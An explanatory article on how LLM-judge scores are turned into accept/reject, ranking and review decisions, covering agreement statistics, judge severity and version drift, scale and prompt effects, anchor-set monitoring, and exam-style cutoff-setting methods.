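# Turning automated judge scores into decisions: cutoffs, rankings and human review

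## What a judge's score is and which decisions are made from it

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or trained to assess an item, usually an answer that another model wrote. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses the term more widely, for any evaluation or labelling of texts or images that people traditionally did. In this wider sense, LLM judges also mark exam essays and assess research papers and funding applications. They work quickly and cheaply, and they do not tire.

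A score leads to a decision only when someone acts on it. An essay that scores 62 out of 100 passes or fails only once an examiner sets a pass mark. The examiner could instead rank the essays, or use the scores to pick a few for a second reading. These decisions depend on different properties of the scores, so a judge that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

### What the judge receives and returns

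A judge receives a prompt that contains the task, the item and instructions for assessing it. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of criteria that sometimes gives the points for each. They may also include a reference answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reference is particularly useful for factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

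The judge may return a single score for the item, a format that researchers call pointwise scoring. A typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* asks for step-by-step reasoning and then one whole number from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". A 6 doesn't show which of the three qualities was lacking. A prompt can instead ask for a separate score on each dimension, such as accuracy or safety. The prompt in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) has the judge write one line per criterion, with a whole number from 1 to 5 and no explanation. The output can also be much coarser. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had their judges mark trivia answers with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

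In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items and picks the better one. Many such verdicts yield a ranking. Comparison can reveal differences that separate scores miss, because separate scores often tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried both formats on the same 7,000 pairs of answers with the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-5. Scores from 0 to 100 left 59.8% of the pairs tied, while direct comparison left 3.9% tied. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, describes an experiment that found a similar pattern in people. Attorneys who compared legal answers in pairs recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, while rubric scores barely recovered it. However, the experimenters had produced the quality levels by prompting, so all dimensions of quality rose and fell together, which need not happen in real answers.

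A comparison cannot establish whether either item is good. If two medical answers are both wrong, a comparison can still rank one above the other. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) therefore treats pointwise scoring as the format for work that needs absolute judgements, such as grading against a rubric.

A judge's scores can conflict with its own verdicts on pairs of answers. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compared the two and found that in 11.6% of the comparisons with a winner, the winner had the lower score.

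### Four uses of a score

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law exams, uses one set of scores for several purposes. An LLM judge receives the exam task, a reference solution and the solution to assess. It scores ten dimensions with fixed weights, ranging from 20 points for a correct result to 2 for formal correctness. The total, out of 100, is converted to the 18-point German grading scale.

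One use of a judge's score is to accept or reject a single item. This requires a cutoff, the lowest score at which an item is accepted. In the law benchmark, a federal ordinance sets the lowest pass at 4 of 18 grade points, which corresponds to 50 of 100 raw points in the conversion table. For most judges, no law sets the cutoff, so someone has to choose it.

Judge scores can also be used to estimate a system's pass rate, the share of its items that clear the cutoff. On up to 581 published exams, the judge passed 83% of the solutions by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4% of those by Meta's Llama 4. Because only the overall rate matters here, errors on single items do less harm than in an accept-or-reject decision, provided that wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out.

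People can also use the scores to rank systems, or to rank several answers to one question and keep the best. Ranking by score needs no cutoff, and it can order systems differently than their pass rates do. On 15 newly written tasks in the same benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had a higher mean score than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (69.3 against 66.6), but GPT-5.4 passed all 15 tasks and Opus 4.7 passed 14. With so few tasks, neither difference is strong evidence that one system is better.

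Finally, a score can determine which items a person reviews. A team might accept the judge's verdict on items with very high or very low scores and send the rest to an expert. The judge can be wrong quite often and still be useful here, as long as most of its errors are among the middle scores, which the expert checks.

### A running example: 1,000 answers

Later sections return to the following invented example. A company has 1,000 answers from a customer-service chatbot. An LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Experts then read all 1,000 and find 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable.

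| Judge's score | Acceptable (experts) | Unacceptable (experts) | Total | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 300 | 20 | 320 | 94% |
| 8 | 200 | 40 | 240 | 83% |
| 7 | 120 | 60 | 180 | 67% |
| 6 | 50 | 80 | 130 | 38% |
| 5 or below | 30 | 100 | 130 | 23% |
| All | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

Suppose the company sets the cutoff at 7. The rule then accepts the top three rows, which contain 740 answers. Of these, 620 are acceptable and 120 are false accepts, meaning unacceptable items that the rule accepts. Of the 260 rejected answers, 180 are unacceptable and 80 are false rejects, meaning acceptable items that the rule rejects.

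*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on two rates that describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable items that the judge passes, here 620 of 700, or 0.886. Specificity is the share of unacceptable items that the judge fails, here 180 of 300, or 0.60, so at this cutoff the judge passes 40% of unacceptable items.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the judge is right about the answers experts found acceptable and the answers they found unacceptable. For a customer who receives an answer the judge accepted, the relevant figure is the share of accepted answers that are acceptable, which is 620 of 740, or 84%. That share also depends on how many bad answers the chatbot produces, so it would fall if the chatbot got much worse while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

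Neither rate is very informative without the other. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case of a judge that passes everything, which has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 and gives every system a pass rate of 100%. Raising the cutoff increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. A cutoff of 8 would reduce false accepts from 120 to 60 but increase false rejects from 80 to 200. Whether that is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

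The pass rate in the example is 74%, compared with 70% according to the experts. The gap is small even though the rule misclassifies 200 answers, because the 80 false rejects offset 80 of the 120 false accepts. A pass rate close to the experts' is therefore weak evidence that the decisions on individual answers are correct.

### Correlation, agreement and calibration

People who vouch for a judge often cite a single statistic, which is easy to overinterpret. Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with human scores. Agreement measures whether the two are the same. Calibration measures how closely a score or stated confidence matches how often people agree with it.

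Five invented items show how far correlation and agreement can come apart.

| Item | Expert's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 10 |

The judge ranks the items in the same order as the expert, and the correlation between their scores is 1, but the judge's scores are all two points too high. This doesn't affect which item is picked as best. With a cutoff of 7, however, the judge's scores admit C, D and E, while the expert would accept only E. Subtracting two points from every judge score or moving the cutoff to 9 would fix this, but the correlation doesn't reveal the offset.

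LLM judges differ enough to matter in severity, meaning how high or low they score overall. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that the severity of twelve judges spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human essay scores were similar (0.47 to 0.56).

The law benchmark has the reverse problem. Nagl and colleagues compared their judge with three human reviewers on each of 45 solutions, and the judge's score was on average only 0.01 points below the reviewers' mean. On individual solutions, however, it typically missed that mean by 10.8 points out of 100. Some scores were too high and others too low, so subtracting a constant would not fix them. The correlation was 0.76, but a judge with a large, easily removed offset could have the same correlation.

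Correlation also depends on which items are included. Landesberg studied the task of picking the best of four answers to the same prompt, across 5,000 prompts. Over all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of this came from prompts whose four answers were all good or all poor, which doesn't help in choosing among them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. Choosing by the judge's score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

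Agreement has a weakness of its own, which is that some of it comes free. In the running example the judge and the experts agree on 800 of 1,000 answers, or 80%. A judge that passed every answer unread would agree on 70%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if two raters kept their own pass rates but assigned passes at random. With pass rates of 74% and 70%, it is 0.74 × 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.30 = 0.596. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or about 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, most of all where one class dominates, which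 is common in safety testing if most answers are harmless.

Which judges look fit for use depends on whether they are assessed by correlation or by kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLMs against three human annotators on 1,994 answers. Of these models, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of the 36 also had a kappa no more than one standard deviation below the human average. Under other limits that Han and colleagues tried, the count ranged from 18 to 33. Calderon and colleagues argue more generally that there is no established criterion for deciding whether an LLM can replace human annotators, and they propose a statistical test for this.

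Calibration is how closely a score, read as a probability, matches the actual frequency. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies a small model trained to mark answers, measures it by sorting the judge's verdicts into bins by predicted probability and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share that was correct. The last column of the running example allows the same check. Experts accepted only 38% of the answers that scored 6 out of 10, so reading that score as a 60% chance of being acceptable would be badly wrong. The company could replace each score with the share in its row. People also call this adjustment calibration, and it requires a labelled sample, which is a set of items that the judge has scored and people have also assessed.

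Adjustment of this kind can work well. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* fitted a curve that turns the gap between two answers' scores into a probability that people prefer the same answer as the judge. Across judges, the predicted and observed rates differed by 5 percentage points on average. By contrast, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the confidence judges reported in themselves significantly overstated how often they were correct. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which tested judges on whether search results were relevant, the judges were about as confident when they wrongly called a result relevant as when they correctly did so.

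Good calibration does not make a judge useful either. A judge that gave all 1,000 answers a probability of 70% would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to tell good answers from bad ones.

### The experts' labels are judgements too

All of these measures treat the human verdict as the truth, but experts often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had decided whether a chatbot's medical answer met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, mostly over borderline answers. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the same test, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.512, about the same as the invented judge's kappa above. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams,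 and the highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points out of 18. A judge's disagreement with one expert is therefore hard to interpret until someone has measured how much a second expert would disagree with the first. Lee and colleagues assume in their calculations that people either agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. The running example makes the same assumption, but with real answers, another expert would have passed some of the 120 false accepts.

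## Why the same score can mean different things

The table of 1,000 answers describes one version of one judge, using one scale and one prompt. If the company changes any of these, the same answer may score a 6 or an 8 instead of a 7, even though the experts' opinion of it hasn't changed. A cutoff of 7 then lets through a different set of answers. Extra information in the prompt, such as the score of an earlier draft, can have the same effect.

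### Some judges are harsher than others

Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, a preprint from August 2026, measures the severity of LLM judges, as educational researchers routinely do with human examiners. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study by writing down the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the scores, which makes it harder to report only the results that turned out well. However, the record is in Sunkavalli's own version control, and no outside party has confirmed its date.

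Twelve LLM judges from four providers scored 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. The human scores came from markers on the online correction platforms where students had submitted the essays. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained raters. Every judge scored each of its essays at least three times. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the halo effect, in which a general impression pulls the scores on separate dimensions together, is stronger in LLM judges than in trained raters.

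On the Brazilian essays, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human markers on average, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. They were the most lenient and the harshest of the twelve judges, 219 points apart, yet their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same (0.50 and 0.53). The other ten judges scored 23 to 148 points below the human markers. Nobody knows how strict those markers were, so the judges may seem harsh partly because the markers were generous, but the spread between the judges does not depend on the human scores.

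On the English essays, the two trained raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the score range, while those of the harshest and most lenient automated judges differed by 15% to 33%. The range across eleven judges will nearly always be wider than the range across two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as among the trained raters.

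Differences of this size change who passes. With a cutoff of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly rejected 56% of all the Brazilian essays.

Subtracting a judge's average offset doesn't always solve the problem, because a judge can score good essays too low and weak ones too high. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this pattern is a statistical artefact. An essay can land in the top fifth because its human score happened to be too high, and any second score would then tend to be lower. To check for this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern held on two of the four essay sets, was absent on one and was reversed on the other.

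Severity also depends on the rubric. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to harsh (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording an English rubric changed the order considerably (0.56). An offset measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

### New versions of the same judge

A company may have to replace its judge because the provider withdraws the model. This happened during the audit, when the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like Sunkavalli's. All five version changes in the audit moved the average score on the Brazilian essays by more than chance would explain.

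| Change of version | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest shift is 13% of the scale. The direction is unpredictable even within one product line, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, the second group would score 133 points lower even if both wrote equally well.

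Suppose an update to the judge lowers every score in the running example by one point. An answer now needs an old score of 8 to reach the cutoff of 7, so the pass rate drops from 74% (740 answers) to 56% (560 answers), and the chatbot appears much worse. The decisions are the same as if the company had kept the old judge and raised the cutoff to 8, with fewer false accepts but many more false rejects. Lowering the cutoff to 6 would restore the old decisions. If the update had instead raised every score by one point, the rule would accept 870 answers, and 80 of the 130 additional answers would be ones the experts had found unacceptable.

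Real updates are rarely this tidy. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download. This let them hold each version fixed, whereas Sunkavalli used models on a provider's servers and could not tell a change in the model from a change in the software that runs it. The judges scored proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Zhang and Yang wanted to test the common assumption that newer judges are harsher, and it did not hold:

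- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set of proposals (0.30 standard deviations), but on a wider pool the difference shrank to 0.11, which is compatible with no change.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a funder had picked the top 30% by score, 59% of the selection would have changed with the update from version 3.1.

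Mistral's average score also rose, but the more serious problem was that its scores lost most of their spread. If a judge gave 930 of the 1,000 answers in the running example a 7, a cutoff of 7 would accept at least 930 of them and a cutoff of 8 at most 70. No cutoff could separate those 930 answers from one another. The model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading a few of them would not have noticed anything wrong. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and the same version's scores did not collapse when it judged computer code.

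Zhang and Yang conclude that the remedy depends on what has changed. If all scores have moved together, recalibration is enough. If the order has changed, the company has to rescore its old items with the new judge, because two answers that used to share a score may now have different ones. A judge that gives almost everything the same score should not be used for that task. Giving both versions the same background facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap between their scores, so the gap did not come from a difference in the information they had.

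### Asking the same judge again

Averaging several calls makes a score steadier. Sunkavalli estimated how well each judge's scores would reproduce if it marked the same essays again, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

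Averaging doesn't correct for severity, because a harsh judge is harsh on every call. On three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained raters. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same gap between stability and accuracy in pairwise comparisons, using 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly (above 0.95), but the order of the answers strongly influenced those verdicts. Every pair appeared in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but for these judges the share was off by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

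Single ratings on a short scale look much less stable. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judges rate each answer ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating in 70% to 80% of the runs, and the least consistent in 40% to 50%. The two results are compatible because Sunkavalli measured a judge's random variation relative to the differences between essays, which are large on a 1,000-point scale, while Girrbach and colleagues counted every change of rating, however small.

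### Bunched scores and ties

A change of one point matters more when most scores lie close together. Girrbach and colleagues had judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Each prompt had two answers, one of which OpenAI's GPT-4 had preferred, and the judges rated each answer on its own, without a reference answer. The preferred answers nearly always got high ratings, often above 8, but some of the strongest judges still gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most answers look good when a judge sees them in isolation.

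The result is many ties. The table shows how often two of the judges rated the preferred answer higher, the same or lower.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

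Both judges produced fewer ties on the longer scale. Llama put most of the newly separated pairs in the right order, but InternLM added as many wrong orderings as right ones, so it did no better than chance on the pairs it had previously tied.

Bunching also makes a cutoff coarse. In the running example, moving the cutoff from 8 to 9 rejects another 240 answers, and no whole-number cutoff lies in between. Averaging the possible ratings, each weighted by the probability the model computes for it before printing one, can give finer scores. If a judge assigns 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the weighted score is 8.4. Girrbach and colleagues found that such scores, which do not vary from run to run, picked the preferred answer at least as often as ordinary ratings did, with gains of up to 5 percentage points. The method failed for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, because the model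 did not follow the required prompt.

### The scale itself

A score of 7 out of 10 from an LLM judge may not mean the same thing as 70 out of 100. To test this, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six LLM judges and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. They compared the judges' average with the students' average using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one side scores consistently higher than the other. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

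This only weakly supports a general rule in favour of 0–5. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, and the best scale varied. It was 0–10 for open-ended chat questions and 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are. More importantly, Li and colleagues compared each judge's scores across the three scales after converting them to a common range. Agreement between a judge's own scores was almost perfect on moral choices, averaging 0.958, but only 0.740 on open-ended chat questions.

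*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as a judge on thirteen scales, some of them deliberately odd, and changed nothing else in the prompt. All scores were converted to a range of 0 to 100. Compared with the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of items across the other twelve scales moved by more than 10 points, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. Tasks that call for judgement, such as rating an essay, were more sensitive to the choice of scale than tasks with a checkable answer (19.9% against 11.8% of items moved by more than 10 points).

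Unusual scales changed scores the most. On one that ran from 0.74 to 1.48, 24% of items moved by more than 10 points. But ordinary scales also gave different results. On a set of difficult user requests, the average score, converted to a score out of 100, was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0–10 and the 0–100 scale. A company that moves from a 10-point to a 100-point scale needs to check which answers pass on the new scale, rather than just multiply its cutoff by ten.

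### A sentence in the prompt

An instructor who finds a judge too generous might tell it to be strict. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had marked each exam, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The judges received the reference solution and a rubric with partial credit. The study then added a three-sentence preamble telling the judge that it was a harsh teaching assistant and should award the minimum defensible score for flawed work. The preamble also said, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

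With this preamble, 14 of 17 open-weights models were off by at least 8 points on average, almost always because they marked far too low. Of those 14, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave an average of 0.00 points, and GLM-4 9B gave 0.56. Model size did not predict how badly a model was affected. The leading closed models became less accurate but remained usable. Their average error rose from 1.86 to 2.75 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

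The word "harsh" did little harm by itself, changing the average error by less than two points in the three models that Habibullah and colleagues examined more closely. Adding only the ban on partial credit made two of the three stop grading. The ban contradicts the rubric, and some outputs reflected both instructions. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions scored zero had written explanations that listed partial credit. This conflict doesn't explain all the failures, and the researchers leave the cause undetermined.

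On a second exam, taken by 1,038 machine learning students, the same preamble made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most models had been too generous on this exam, so the preamble cancelled part of an existing error. An instructor who tested it only on the seven models that improved would wrongly conclude that it improves grading. Light additional training on about 3,900 human-graded examples from both exams made five smaller models almost insensitive to harsh preambles.

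### Earlier scores in the prompt

Some systems send a rejected answer back for revision and then judge it again, with its earlier score still in the prompt. That score may pull the new one towards it, an effect called anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight judges on 20 fixed answers of moderate to good quality. Scores ran from 0 to 5, and an answer needed at least 4 to be acceptable. In one version of the prompt, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the rubric. In another, it also saw a statement that the answer was a revision, the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from scores below 4.

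Seven of the eight judges scored the same answers lower when the prompt contained this history. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The history contained more than the earlier score, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop that score caused. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing answer, an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9, which suggests that the presence of the history mattered more than the value of the score.

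Prompting did not solve the problem. On a summarisation task, GPT-4.1 gave scores 0.43 points lower with the history, 0.46 points lower when the prompt told it to disregard earlier scores, and 0.63 points lower when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. Without the warning, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the prompt contained the label.

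In a real revision process, an earlier score carries some information about the answer, unlike the random scores in this experiment, so giving it some weight is not necessarily a mistake. But the judge's second score is then not an independent check, and a much improved answer may fail because its first draft was poor. The simplest safeguard is to leave the history out of the prompt.

### Re-scoring a fixed anchor set

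If the pass rate in the running example drops from 74% to 56% one week, either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside some items with human labels, called an anchor set (unrelated to anchoring). The judge rescores these at regular intervals, mixed in with its normal work. The items and their labels never change, so if their scores move beyond the judge's usual random variation, the judge must have changed. If the anchor scores stay within that range while the pass rate falls, the company should look at the chatbot.

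Sunkavalli found that re-scoring a set of just 20 essays under the old and new versions of the judge would detect four of the five shifts in the table above at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two versions of Claude Opus took about 100 essays. A company should therefore decide on the smallest shift that would affect its decisions before choosing how many essays to re-score. Tracking only the judge's agreement with people is less efficient and doesn't show whether scores have gone up or down.

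Anchor essays with human scores can also be used to correct the judge's scores. Without correction, the judges' typical error on new Brazilian essays was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 10, 30 or 100 anchor essays, reduced it to 167, 162 and 160 points. Most of the gain came from the first 10 anchors. Most of the error remained because subtracting a constant cannot correct disagreements about individual essays. For Nova Lite at the cutoff of 600, an offset from 100 anchors reduced false rejects from 56% to 10% of all essays but raised false accepts from 1% to 16%. That still left 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the cutoff, and Sunkavalli concluded that none of the twelve judges was fit to make such decisions alone.

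Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new version goes into use. It tests whether the scores have collapsed onto a few values, then whether their order has changed more than it would between two runs of the same version, and finally whether all scores have moved together. They settled the thresholds after seeing much of their data, although the rule also gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of models. Anchors should resemble the items the judge normally scores. For Gemma, the shift on the constructed proposals was nearly three times as large as on the wider pool, so a company that corrected its scores by the larger figure would have overcorrected.

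## How to choose a cutoff, and how far any cutoff is arbitrary

Even if a judge's severity never changed, someone would still have to choose a cutoff. In the running example, a cutoff of 7 accepts 740 answers and a cutoff of 8 accepts 560, and the scores alone are no basis for preferring one to the other. Exam boards faced this problem long before LLM judges existed, so much of the relevant literature is about school and professional exams. There are four common ways to choose a cutoff: take a round number or a verbal label from the scale, fix the share of items to accept, ask experts what a barely acceptable item would score, or compare the harm from false accepts with the harm from false rejects.

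### Round numbers and labels

The easiest method is to pick a number that sounds right, such as 7 out of 10. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) gives examples from American education. One specialist always required two-thirds of the questions correct, another 70% and a third 90%, and none of them considered how hard the questions would be. But the meaning of a pass mark depends on that difficulty. In a New Jersey assessment, seventh-graders averaged 86% on addition problems written vertically and 46% on problems written horizontally. With a pass mark of 70%, the average score would have been a pass on the vertical format and a fail on the horizontal one. Picking a round number therefore assumes that a given score always means the same thing, which is false for LLM judges because they differ in severity.

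Verbal labels work only if the judge and the company understand the words in the same way. The pass mark in German law exams, labelled *ausreichend* ("sufficient"), is only 4 out of 18 points, but Nagl and colleagues explain that the scale is deliberately severe, and about 30% of candidates fail the first state examination.

### A fixed acceptance rate

A company can also decide what share of items to accept and set the cutoff that produces that share. This is the natural method when capacity is limited. Glass notes that civil-service exams had no pass mark. The examiners ranked the candidates and counted down from the top until they had filled the available jobs.

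Rate matching is a version of this method in which the judge accepts the same share of items as people would. The experts in the running example accepted 70%, and the closest cutoff is 7, which accepts 74%. To accept exactly 700 answers, the company would have to take the 560 that scored 8 or more and choose 140 of the 180 that scored 7. If the match is exact, there are as many false accepts as false rejects, because every false accept takes the place of an acceptable answer. Rate matching therefore cannot allow for the fact that one error may be much worse than the other.

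A rule that accepts a fixed share of answers, such as the top 70%, has the advantage of using only the order of the scores, so an update that lowered every score by one point would not change which answers are accepted. However, the rule assumes that the quality of the answers stays the same. If a chatbot improved until 900 of 1,000 answers were acceptable, the rule would reject at least 200 good answers. If the chatbot got worse and only 500 were acceptable, the rule would accept at least 200 bad ones.

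Exam boards often end up considering pass rates even when they set out not to. Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, gives the example of a certification exam for teachers in Georgia. The board set a pass mark that represented the least a teacher could know, then lowered it further to be safe. Too few candidates passed during a teacher shortage, so the board replaced the pass mark with one that yielded enough teachers. Shepard recommends considering pass rates openly from the start, together with experts' views of what candidates should know. She describes a method by Hofstee in which panellists state the highest and lowest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and a formula finds a compromise.

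### Expert standard-setting

The Angoff method, which W. H. Angoff described in 1971, derives a pass mark from the questions themselves. It works as follows:

1. The organisers assemble a panel. Shepard advises them to include different areas of expertise and, where the decision is political, different values.
2. The panel describes a person who only just deserves to pass.
3. Each panellist reads every question and estimates the probability that this person would answer it correctly. Angoff suggested picturing many such people and estimating how many of them would succeed.
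4. Each panellist adds up the probabilities. Someone who gives 80% to each of ten questions arrives at a cutoff of 8.
5. The panel combines the individual cutoffs, by averaging them or by meeting to agree on one.

A company could adapt this to an LLM judge that checks answers against a rubric. Suppose the rubric has five yes-or-no criteria, and one expert thinks a barely acceptable answer would meet them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 3.6. A second expert's probabilities add up to 4.2. The average is 3.9, so an answer would have to meet four of the five criteria to pass. If the company used only the second expert's figure, an answer would have to meet all five.

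The method assumes that panellists can picture the same borderline case and estimate its chances. Marking a multiple-choice test takes no judgement, but using an LLM judge adds the assumption that it applies the criteria as the panel does. A harsh judge would deny credit for criteria that an answer meets, and so reject answers that the panel meant to accept.

The Contrasting Groups method avoids this problem because it starts from the scores that items actually received. Experts sort items into acceptable and unacceptable without looking at the scores, and the cutoff goes where the two score distributions cross, which minimises the total number of errors. In the running example, the cutoff is 7 because acceptable answers outnumber unacceptable ones at a score of 7 (120 to 60) but not at 6 (50 to 80). The method can still give absurd results when the groups overlap heavily. On a New Jersey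 mathematics test for eleventh-graders, every student would have met the pass mark it produced.

A 1976 study by Andrew and Hecht showed how much a pass mark depends on the method used to set it. Eight panellists set a pass mark for a 180-question professional exam using each of two methods that resemble Angoff's. Ebel's method required 69% correct answers and Nedelsky's required 46%. Glass estimated, under rough assumptions about the distribution of scores, that 7% of candidates would pass by Ebel's standard and 63% by Nedelsky's. Shepard cites a later comparison in which 23% of surgery candidates failed under Nedelsky's method and 46% failed under a variant of Ebel's.

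Hambleton, a measurement researcher, replied that such gaps do not invalidate the methods, because the methods define competence differently and the differences are predictable. Shepard rejected this defence, arguing that a school board that wants to know who is competent cannot tell which definition a method uses. Someone who can tell is able to choose the method that gives the result they want. She reports that the committee for a landscape architecture exam switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's to pass more candidates.

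Two panels may also reach nearly the same average even when the members within each differ widely, so Shepard advises panels to report the spread and examine the reasons for it.

### The costs of the two errors

A cutoff can also be derived from how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is acceptable. If the company accepts the answer, the chance of a false accept is 1 − *p*. If it rejects the answer, the chance of a false reject is *p*. The expected costs are:

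expected cost of accepting = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false accept

expected cost of rejecting = *p* × cost of a false reject

Accepting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower. Solving for *p* gives the rule:

accept if *p* > cost of a false accept / (cost of a false accept + cost of a false reject)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so the company doesn't need to put a monetary value on either. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a false accept is three times as bad as a false reject, the threshold is 3/4, and if it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

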